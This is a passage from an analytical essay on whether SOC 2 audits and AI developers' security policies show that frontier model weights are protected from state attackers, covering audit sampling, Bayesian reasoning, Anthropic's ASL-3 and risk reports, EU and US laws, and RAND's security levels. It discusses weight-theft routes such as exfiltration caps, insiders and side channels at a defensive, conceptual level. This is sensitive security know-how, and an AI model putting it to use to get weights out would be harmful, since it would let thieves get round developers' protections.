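So even if about 11% of the changes, or some 226, were unapproved, an auditor would still see a perfect sample about one time in twenty. The true rate may well be much lower.

This is good enough for many purposes. When errors are random, the damage tends to grow with the error rate, so an auditor who shows that the rate is low also shows that the damage is small. For example, if 1% of a company's invoices are wrong by the full amount, its revenue is wrong by around 1%.

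Suppose 1% of changes, 20 out of 2,000, skipped approval. An auditor's random sample of 25 would include none of them about 78% of the time. An intruder who wants to slip code into the system that serves the model would look specifically for an emergency procedure that skips approval, or an old repository where nobody turned on the approval requirement, and may need only one such gap. A 1% failure rate could therefore still allow the theft of all the model's weights.

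Even a much larger sample can leave room for unapproved changes. To bring the limit down from 11% to 1%, the auditor needs to test 299 changes and find no exceptions, and that result would still be compatible with about 20 unapproved changes. A limit of 0.1% would take nearly 3,000, more than the company made, so it is easier to check all of them, which software can often do. This is a real improvement for controls that leave a complete record, but it doesn't help with changes that are missing from the record, such as those made on a server the company has forgotten it owns. Auditors are supposed to test whether a company's lists are complete, but an intruder will be looking for whatever those lists leave out.

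Auditors have always dealt with people who seek out weak controls, such as embezzlers, and *International Standard on Auditing 200* covers misstatements from fraud as well as error. But a fraud has to be large before it matters to the accounts as a whole, and a large fraud is more likely to leave traces in them, such as missing cash, stock that doesn't exist or customers who never pay. An auditor can miss a small fraud and still give a correct opinion. With model weights, a single theft can be a total loss, and nothing is missing afterwards because the developer still has its copy.

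### Thirty-eight ways in

An attacker can choose among types of attack as well as among individual failures. Some of RAND's 38 ways of attacking a model overlap, and not all of them involve the weights, but 38 is a plausible number for a rough calculation. Assume that the developer blocks each route with 95% probability and that the routes are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that all of them hold is

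0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14.

An attacker who picked one of the 38 routes at random would fail 95% of the time, but one who can find an open route, or try them all, fails only 14% of the time. To have a 90% chance of holding every route, the developer would need to hold each one with a probability of 0.9^(1/38), or about 99.7%. Each route could then fail only about 1 time in 360, instead of 1 in 20.

This calculation overstates the developer's risk in one respect, because an attacker can't always try every route when failed attempts may raise an alarm. But a state attacker has a year or more and can study the target from outside before touching its systems.

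Independence is a bigger assumption, and it is probably false, because the quality of a developer's security team is likely to affect many routes at once. If there is a 90% chance that the team is good and blocks each route 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is poor and blocks each only 59% of the time, the average for each route is still 95%. But the chance that all 38 hold is about 61%, because a good team holds all of them 68% of the time and a poor one almost never does (0.9 × 0.68 ≈ 0.61). If the routes always held or failed together, the chance would be 95%, the same as for a single route.

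Correlation can also be negative. If a developer with a fixed budget neglects its buildings to strengthen its network, one route tends to be weak when another is strong, and the chance that every route holds may fall below 14%. If we know only that each route has a 95% chance of holding, the overall chance could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

Within a single route, correlation between layers is bad for the defender. Suppose an intruder has to get past four layers, each of which stops 80% of attempts. If the layers are independent, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of attempts get through, so the route stops 99.84% of them, above the 99.7% target. With four such layers on every route, all 38 routes would hold with about 94% probability. But if all four layers depend on the same administrator's password, whoever steals it gets through all of them, and the route may be no stronger than one layer.

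A SOC 2 auditor tests controls mostly one by one, against the criteria they support. These tests can provide good evidence that each control exists and works as management described it. But to know how the controls fail together, someone has to consider what a particular attacker would do after getting past the first one.

### How much should a clean opinion change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the evidence in a clean opinion. It says that the probability of something after seeing evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Here,

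P(kind of developer, given a clean opinion) = P(kind) × P(clean opinion, given the kind) ÷ P(clean opinion).

Suppose there are three kinds of developer. A weak developer could lose its weights to ordinary criminals. A criminal-resistant developer would stop criminals but not a state, and a state-resistant developer would stop both. All the numbers below are invented. Before seeing a developer's report, we consider the three kinds equally likely. A weak developer gets a clean opinion with probability 0.6, and each of the other two kinds gets one with probability 0.95.

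| Kind of developer | Before any report | Chance of a clean opinion | After a clean opinion | After failing to get one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Criminal-resistant | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| State-resistant | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The clean opinion lowers the probability that the developer is weak from 0.33 to 0.24. It also raises the probability that the developer can stop a state from 0.33 to 0.38, but only because weakness is now less likely. The odds between the other two kinds of developer are unchanged, so a clean opinion should reassure a customer only slightly. Failure to get one is much stronger evidence, since it raises the probability of weakness to 0.80, and a customer should worry about a frontier developer that has tried and failed.

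Equal starting probabilities are a generous assumption. Suppose instead that 50% of developers are weak, 48% could stop criminals but not a state, and only 2% could stop a state. A clean opinion then raises the probability that a developer could stop a state from 2% to about 2.5%. Even if auditors never passed a weak developer, it would rise only to 4%.

The pass rate for weak developers also matters, and it may be higher than 0.6. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the compliance firm Schellman describes cheap SOC 2 reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". If weak developers got clean opinions 90% of the time, a clean opinion would lower the probability of weakness only from 0.33 to 0.32. A buyer who knows that a careful firm did the work can reasonably use a lower pass rate.

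The most questionable assumption is that criminal-resistant and state-resistant developers pass equally often. State-resistant developers might pass more often, perhaps because a company that prepares for spies is also better at paperwork. But if criminal-resistant developers pass 95% of the time, then even if every state-resistant developer passed, a clean opinion would multiply the odds of state-resistance over criminal-resistance by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. State-resistant developers could also pass less often, because an auditor may find more lapses at a developer like B. If they passed only 90% of the time, a clean opinion would be very slight evidence that a developer was merely criminal-resistant.

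These calculations use only the fact that the opinion is clean, not what else a customer learns from the full report. To tell the two stronger kinds of developer apart, a customer needs evidence that one kind would produce much more often than the other, such as the results of a realistic attack.

### No standard offers certainty

An accountant could fairly reply that all this holds SOC 2 to an impossible standard if nobody can promise that the weights are safe. AICPA (2017), in a flyer for its cybersecurity examination, acknowledges that even a highly mature security programme leaves some risk of an undetected breach. RAND also hedges, especially about SL5.

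The reply is right about certainty, but more certainty would not fix the problem. Suppose a perfect auditor examines the same three kinds of developer, passing every developer that keeps its commitments and failing every other. If weak developers always break their commitments and the other two kinds always keep theirs, the probabilities after a clean opinion are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Even though the auditor has made no mistakes, the customer still faces an even chance that a state could steal the weights.

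Naming the attacker would help even if the answer remained uncertain. Suppose a developer's controls block each of the 38 routes with 99.9% probability against a criminal gang and 95% against an intelligence service. Under the independence assumption, the chance that all 38 stay blocked is 96% against the gang and 14% against the service. An auditor could truthfully call the first figure high and the second low, though the controls are the same. If a report gives "reasonable assurance" without naming an attacker, the reader can't tell which figure it refers to.

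RAND's hedged claim about SL5 is more useful here than a confident SOC 2 opinion because people can argue about whether it is true. They can ask whether a given defence would stop a thousand experts with a billion dollars, and a critic can point to a route such a team would use. The US nuclear regulator also asks for "high assurance" rather than certainty, but it tells the operator what kind of attacker to prepare for.

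## What do AI developers and AI laws say about state attackers?

Anthropic's published list of the attackers its security is meant to stop does not include a state that deliberately targets the company. Anthropic also has a SOC 2 Type II report, which is compatible with that exclusion, and it has mentioned both in the same documents. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels instead of writing its own list, and OpenAI describes good practices. Most AI laws let each developer decide which attackers to plan for.

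### Who Anthropic plans to stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a separate standard from RAND's SL3. The security part of ASL-3 aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) specifies which attackers this covers.

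| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new chains of attack or a recruited insider |
| Groups outside government | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build attacks on undiscovered software flaws |
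| Insiders | "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised |

Unlike the trust services criteria, Anthropic's standard specifies which attackers the controls should stop. A critic can object to Anthropic's choice of attackers, or argue that the controls would fail against some of them. The phrase "most attackers" is weaker than it sounds, though, because most attackers are amateurs and criminals. A company could stop nearly all attackers and still be vulnerable to the few with the largest budgets.

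Anthropic's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers has changed. In 2025 it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. ASL-3 addressed the risk that a model might help people with an undergraduate-level education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain much less from that help. By February 2026, the reason given in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

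The first reason is that the protection isn't needed, and the second is that Anthropic doesn't have it. The second is more candid and more worrying. The first doesn't fully address theft by states, because a state might want the weights for espionage or cyber operations, or to catch up with American developers.

SOC 2 appears in both documents. In 2025 Anthropic listed SOC 2 Type 2 among its "compliance attestations and certifications", next to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, a similar one for managing AI. In 2026 it wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with these three frameworks, while extending them to cover risks specific to model weights. So Anthropic apparently thinks the frameworks need additions to cover those risks adequately.

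The next paragraph of the *Risk Report* puts nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It tells a customer much more about the risk of theft by a state than the reference to SOC 2 does. An auditor could accept everything in that paragraph and still give a clean opinion, as with the hypothetical developer A.

### Ten controls

The *Risk Report* describes ten "notable" security controls:

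- limits on the rate of outgoing data, which make it slower and more conspicuous to copy terabytes of weights;
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights;
- a list of approved software, with everything else blocked on employees' devices;
- physical security keys for logging in, which resist fake login pages;
- a rule that only approved devices managed by Anthropic can connect to systems containing weights;
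- technical blocks on saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter;
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts;
- separation between parts of the network that differ in sensitivity;
- central collection of security logs, with automated detection of anomalies;
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

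These controls are only a selection. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 new controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of its target range of 5% to 10%.

The list is strong by ordinary commercial standards. Two of the controls, approval by a second person and a cap on outgoing data, also appeared at the hypothetical developer B, which had planned for an attack by an intelligence service. Anthropic has both and still doesn't claim it can stop such an attack. A reader can learn little from a control's name about how strong an attack it can withstand, because that depends on details such as how low the cap is and who can grant exceptions to it.

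The cap on outbound data determines how long a theft takes. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them out takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, 18 or 19 days at 10 megabits per second, and about six months at 1 megabit per second. A criminal gang might give up or get caught before then. An OC4 operation has a year, so even the tightest of these caps won't stop it unless somebody notices the leak, and the cap is useful mainly because it gives defenders more time to do so.

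Anthropic seems to understand this. In 2025 it called its limits "preliminary" and hoped to lower the rates enough that even an intruder who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Outsiders can't check how far Anthropic has got. The company listed the same ten controls in a second risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It had good reason to do so, since the caveats would help a thief, but the public now has a list of controls without the exceptions a capable attacker would look for.

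### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request such access for a limited time. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a trained spy in the marketing department is a basic insider, and a careless researcher who can request an hour on the right cluster is a sophisticated one. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who can most easily reach the weights.

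The definition may also cover people who don't work for Anthropic. The company offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose machines must process the weights to answer customers. On an internet forum, a critic argued that anyone at a cloud partner with physical or digital access to those machines fits the definition. The critic estimated that this would exclude at least hundreds of people from the threat model, many of them at companies whose interests differ from Anthropic's, and said that a reader of the policy would be unlikely to realise it. Anthropic's side replied that thousands of people at its partners do not have authorised access to the weights. The critic answered that authorisation was irrelevant because the definition concerns access to systems.

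The critic has the better case on the wording. Anthropic wrote "systems that process model weights", and a technician who can open a server has access to such a system, even without authorisation to read its files. The reply has some merit on security, because being near a machine is very different from being able to copy encrypted data from it. Anthropic also requires partners to have equivalent controls, including logs, penetration tests, approval for access and protection against insider threats. These requirements would make little sense if Anthropic had excluded everyone at its partners from the threats it defends against.

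The dispute has limited bearing on theft by states, because Anthropic's 2025 document excludes all state-compromised insiders from ASL-3's scope, wherever they work. It does affect the case of a cloud technician bribed by a criminal gang or a rival company. If the critic is right, ASL-3 doesn't cover that case either.

Outside firms have already been a route to unauthorized model access. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the then-restricted Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company closed the route within hours of learning of it, and nobody reached the weights. Use of a model is a much smaller loss than a copy of it, but these contractors were not spies and still had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

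SL3 on RAND's scale should stop both crime syndicates and insiders with authorised access. Anthropic aims to stop syndicates but not its own privileged employees, so its target is slightly below SL3, whatever an outside reviewer finds.

### SL4 for the industry

Anthropic thinks some models need protection from states. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ most on security.

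| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plans | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses of the model | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
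| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious research projects on security, and comprehensive logs of its own AI development | Roughly SL4, so that theft would not help even teams backed by leading states to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. In the other two rows, it recommends SL4 for the industry but promises less itself. It writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

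Its explanation is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This argument has some force for weight theft, because a state that finds one developer well defended can steal a similar model from another. SL4 at a single company therefore protects the world less than SL4 everywhere.

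But the argument is weaker for security than for a pause. A thief can't get the best model from anyone but its developer, so protecting it does some good whatever rivals do. Most security spending also doesn't require a company to stop training models, although strict isolation would slow it down. Anthropic may be right that no company could afford SL4 alone. That would be a reason for a law, and the policy does favour third-party oversight of all frontier developers.

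The recommendation is also unusual in excluding some attackers. Security should match the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If China joined a credible agreement, a Chinese intelligence service would presumably no longer count, and the required level of security might fall even though that service was as capable as before. This is sensible if the agreement would restrain its members from stealing, but that seems optimistic, because states routinely spy on countries with which they have treaties.

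By Anthropic's account, the recommendation of SL4 did not yet apply in February. The *Risk Report* judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not yet help experts create new biological or chemical weapons and was far from automating research. By August, models scored too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to measure further progress. A company in that position can't easily tell how much time it has to build stronger defences.

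### August and December 2026

Anthropic published the second risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Appendix 6.4 deals with weight security. As *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises it, ASL-3 was still meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new attacks on undiscovered flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, met the higher bar. Faisal reports that the company also called its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 not good enough, and was investing heavily to improve it.

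Anthropic's admission about itself is strong evidence, because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public. Its statement about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and its own gap looks less embarrassing if everyone shares it.

The appendix gives three reasons why the problem is getting harder. First, new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. Second, models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers who use the models. Third, as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with other ways of getting a model's abilities without its restrictions.

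The title of The Next Web's article refers to another disclosure in the same document. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on the models. This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. A control therefore failed on one route for eleven months, with no log of the failure, at a company that had already been through a SOC 2 Type II examination, though the failure was unrelated to weight theft. That examination may well not have covered this control.

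The *Financial Times* story of 4 December, which put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, fits what Anthropic had already disclosed. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council in the White House and has since looked into security at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the newspaper on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another assessment from 2026, rated frontier companies slightly higher, at broadly SL3.

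Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems could matter to whether the company meets SL3 or falls just short. It matters much less to whether the company could stop a state, because the reviewers and Anthropic agree on that question. The case against OpenAI is weaker, since it depends more on the unnamed sources and on Rosen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, but that was three years ago and did not involve weights.

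EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to a company, not a particular model. That makes it broader than most SOC 2 reports, which matters because a thief may start in a part of the company that the SOC 2 reports given to customers don't describe.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

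### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels (SLs). They recommend roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind notes that strong security at one developer is worth much less if others don't adopt it.

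The ranking is surprising because SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals with budgets of about $10,000. A crime syndicate might be able to steal a model protected only to that level, even if the model could help it build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind may do better in practice, since it can use the defences of Google, which has long experience of state hackers. But the framework's published target for such a model is lower than ASL-3, which Anthropic designed for a similar danger.

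The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security requirements to a model's capability in dangerous areas. A model with "High" capability needs security controls of a matching standard, which the framework describes through practices such as threat modelling, layered defences, restricted access and regular checks by outside auditors. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This promise is stricter than Anthropic's present one, but it is harder to judge because the framework, like the trust services criteria, doesn't specify which class of attacker the controls must stop.

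Both companies also offer customers SOC 2 reports. OpenAI's covers its programming interface and business versions of ChatGPT, and Google's cover many of its cloud services, including those through which it sells AI models. The reports may not extend beyond these paid services to the clusters where the companies train and store unreleased models, which a state might want more than released ones.

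### Laws in Europe and the United States

Of the laws discussed here, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to making developers name the attackers they defend against. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not specify what the protection must be adequate against. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done so.

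The Code requires each developer to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of what the developer's models can do now and are likely to do later. The Code also lists security measures, such as a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews, but a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

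The Code requires a developer to specify which attackers it will defend against, but largely lets the developer choose them. The developer does not have to include states. The March 2025 draft used RAND's SL3 as its minimum. The final version dropped the reference to RAND, though the attackers it requires developers to include are much the same as those in OC3.

Whether the Code covers state attackers then depends on its phrase about other expected attackers. A developer that has warned investors about applicants with false identities, or has said publicly that states are a growing threat to its weights, would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers. It could reply that a goal has to be achievable, and that nobody can yet stop a determined state. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could reject that argument, but the Code's text doesn't settle the question.

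The Security Goal could also improve SOC 2 reports. An auditor might treat it as a system requirement and judge a signatory's controls against the attackers listed in it. A clean opinion does not have to address state attackers now. It would have to if the goal included them, but not if the goal covered only criminals and insiders.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, does not single out state attackers. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The developer decides which attackers to defend against and which controls to use. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable protections against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", the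 security industry's usual term for patient, well-funded groups that often work for governments. Anthropic handles SB 53's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents, according to the *Risk Report*.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights and quietly studied them would probably not trigger a report under that heading. The EU's Code is stricter. Its signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it. Both rules depend on the developer detecting the theft.

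The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had stronger wording than California's SB 53. It would have required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", and to report certain thefts of weights even before anyone was hurt. "Sophisticated actors" is vaguer than RAND's definitions, since it could mean a skilled gang or a major state's entire cyber service, but it would have given a regulator some basis for rejecting a security plan that covered only amateurs. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

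The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to write the framework into its contracts. The subjects include insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, with priority for the most capable systems. As the customer, the department, rather than the developer, can decide how strong the protection must be, and it knows a great deal about foreign intelligence services. But the requirements reach a developer through its defence contracts, so they might not apply to a commercial model that the developer keeps on a separate system, even if a state would like to steal it just as much.

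| Law | Does it name an attacker? | Who chooses the controls? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | The developer must, and has to include non-state outsiders and insiders | The developer, from a list of measures or their equivalents |
| California's SB 53 | No, only "internal or external parties" | The developer, which must publish its approach and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Loosely, as "sophisticated actors" | The developer, within what is reasonable |
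| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | It leaves this to the Department of Defense | The department, for contractors |

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a national framework under which frontier developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and publish the results. They would answer to a government agency with the power to act. Such an agency could also decide which attackers developers must protect their weights from, which neither the AICPA nor California has done.

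## What does a security standard written against state attackers require?

If a law required developers to protect weights from states, they would still need to know how. In 2024 RAND addressed this by working out what each class of attacker could do and which controls would stop it. In 2026 a task force began turning RAND's top level, SL5, into a detailed standard. Both documents call for much more than the SOC 2 criteria do, but complying with either would not prove that a system could withstand an attack by a state.

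### From attackers to controls

RAND drew on published literature and on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The others were security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

After defining its five classes of attacker, RAND listed ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. The 38 vectors range from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre with soldiers. RAND included a vector if it met any of three conditions:

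- somebody had used it successfully in the real world;
- most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely;
- several experts testified that attackers had used it, though the evidence was not public.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could use the vector to get closer to the weights of an average technology company with SL1 security. It also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to use it. A major state could easily storm a data centre, for example, but might not risk retaliation.

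RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue with one another. The final scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that criminals could not do something they had already done.

The last step goes from scores to controls. If *s*(*v*, *k*) is the score of vector *v* for attacker class *k*, defences against *v* first appear at security level

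min {*k* : *s*(*v*, *k*) > 1}.

If an attack vector scores 1, the minimum, for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, the defences against it start at SL4 and also apply at SL5. The cutoff is cautious because any score above the minimum is enough to include defences. RAND then adjusted the lists with more advice from the experts, since controls interact and a good defence needs backup controls.

Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that plans only for criminals and insiders could therefore apply RAND's method correctly and still have no specific defence against those eight vectors, which a state might use.

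### One vector from start to finish

Computers give off heat, sound and radio waves, and their power use varies with what they are doing. An attacker can sometimes work out secret data from these signals, which is called a side-channel attack.

RAND had plenty of evidence for including this vector. Americans have known about the problem since the Second World War. The CIA once used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up a cipher machine's signals. More recently, researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

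A thief who can get the encrypted weights by another route may need these signals only to steal the key that decrypts them. Many experts think the signals carry too little data for anyone to steal a whole model this way. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

The experts disagreed about side channels more than about most other vectors. The defences that RAND settled on become stricter with each level:

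- At SL3, the weights stay on machines that no other organisation uses. This also prevents leaks between customers who share cloud hardware.
- At SL4, the machines can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it.
- At SL5, the developer adds noise and time delays to disguise the signals. The model also takes a constant time to process requests, so an observer can't learn anything from how long it takes.

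The first defences aimed mainly at leaking signals appear at SL4, so the experts presumably thought that leading cyber powers could exploit those signals and that criminals mostly couldn't. This is debatable, because a crime syndicate with $1 million can afford $3,000 of equipment. But it would also need rare expertise and a way to get close to the machines, which may be harder to buy.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

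Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The most important change at SL3 is that even authorised researchers can't read the weight files directly. RAND suggests that they instead use a few simple functions that the security team has checked, run any code on a server with a cap on its output, or work freely in a room that has an isolated network and that no storage device may enter or leave.

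For the second option, RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A single thief would need 1,000 months to copy a 1-terabyte model. However, RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption a single thief needs a little over eight years, but an attacker who controls all 50 accounts needs only two months. The quota is a good defence against one disgruntled employee and a poor one against a state that has broken into every researcher's computer, unless somebody notices. (RAND's other example, a cap of 1% of the weights' size per year for a whole server, is much stricter.)

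SL3 also has stronger measures against insiders. Everyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months, and two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Special hardware must limit how fast data can leave, and the weights must stay in a setup physically separate from the outside world except for a few controlled connections. RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

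Other SL4 measures address the ways a state can use people. The developer vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and hires security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Its security team must be able to find zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor and other defenders.

SL5 requires the weights to be completely isolated, except for copies in production use. Nobody enters the secure area without supervision, and there are no spare keys. Critical hardware and software come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if this keeps the service offline.

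The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. The standard calls for so many layers partly because a state may have dozens of zero-days. If an attacker has an even chance of breaking each layer and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 4 at SL3, 1 in 16 at SL4 and 1 in 256 at SL5. RAND wants reviewers to test every layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

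RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Many of the SL5 measures still needed development, although RAND left out any that required novel research.

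### Three criteria beside the levels

Here are three of the trust services criteria next to the closest measures in RAND's benchmarks.

| Trust services criterion | SL3 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CC6.1: access controls over protected information assets | Authorised users reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; at most 20 people can make copies | No spare keys or alternative means of access; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
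| CC6.4: entry to buildings for authorised personnel only | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines; frequent searches for intruders, for example every hour | Supervision of everyone inside; rigorous, routine inspection of devices; more guards than at SL4 |
| CC6.7: restrictions on the transmission, movement and removal of information | For users who run their own code, a cap on output or an isolated room; approval by several people, including a senior executive, for any full copy | A completely isolated network, except for production use; rules that prevent even approved staff from taking out large amounts of data |

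A developer at either level could satisfy all three criteria. A developer well below SL3 could also satisfy them with an ordinary password system, a badge reader on the door and a rule against emailing confidential files.

Many of RAND's measures are easy to check. An auditor can count the people who are able to copy the weights, or the locked doors on the way to a server. It is much harder to tell whether 20 people and two doors are the right numbers.

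### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of what a developer would need to build to reach SL5. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

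The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, one NIST control requires access vestibules (small spaces between two interlocking doors, which stop people from following others in) but leaves the locations blank. The overlay fills in the blank with every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", a hardened area for systems that can reach the protected models.

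Overlays vary in strictness. NIST's (2026) draft outline of its own overlay for predictive AI is based on the same catalogue but assumes that a breach would have only a "moderate" impact, while Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker.

The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. That is only a small part of what SL5 would need, and later versions will add the rest. Thiergart and colleagues started with buildings, hardware and staff because these take the longest:

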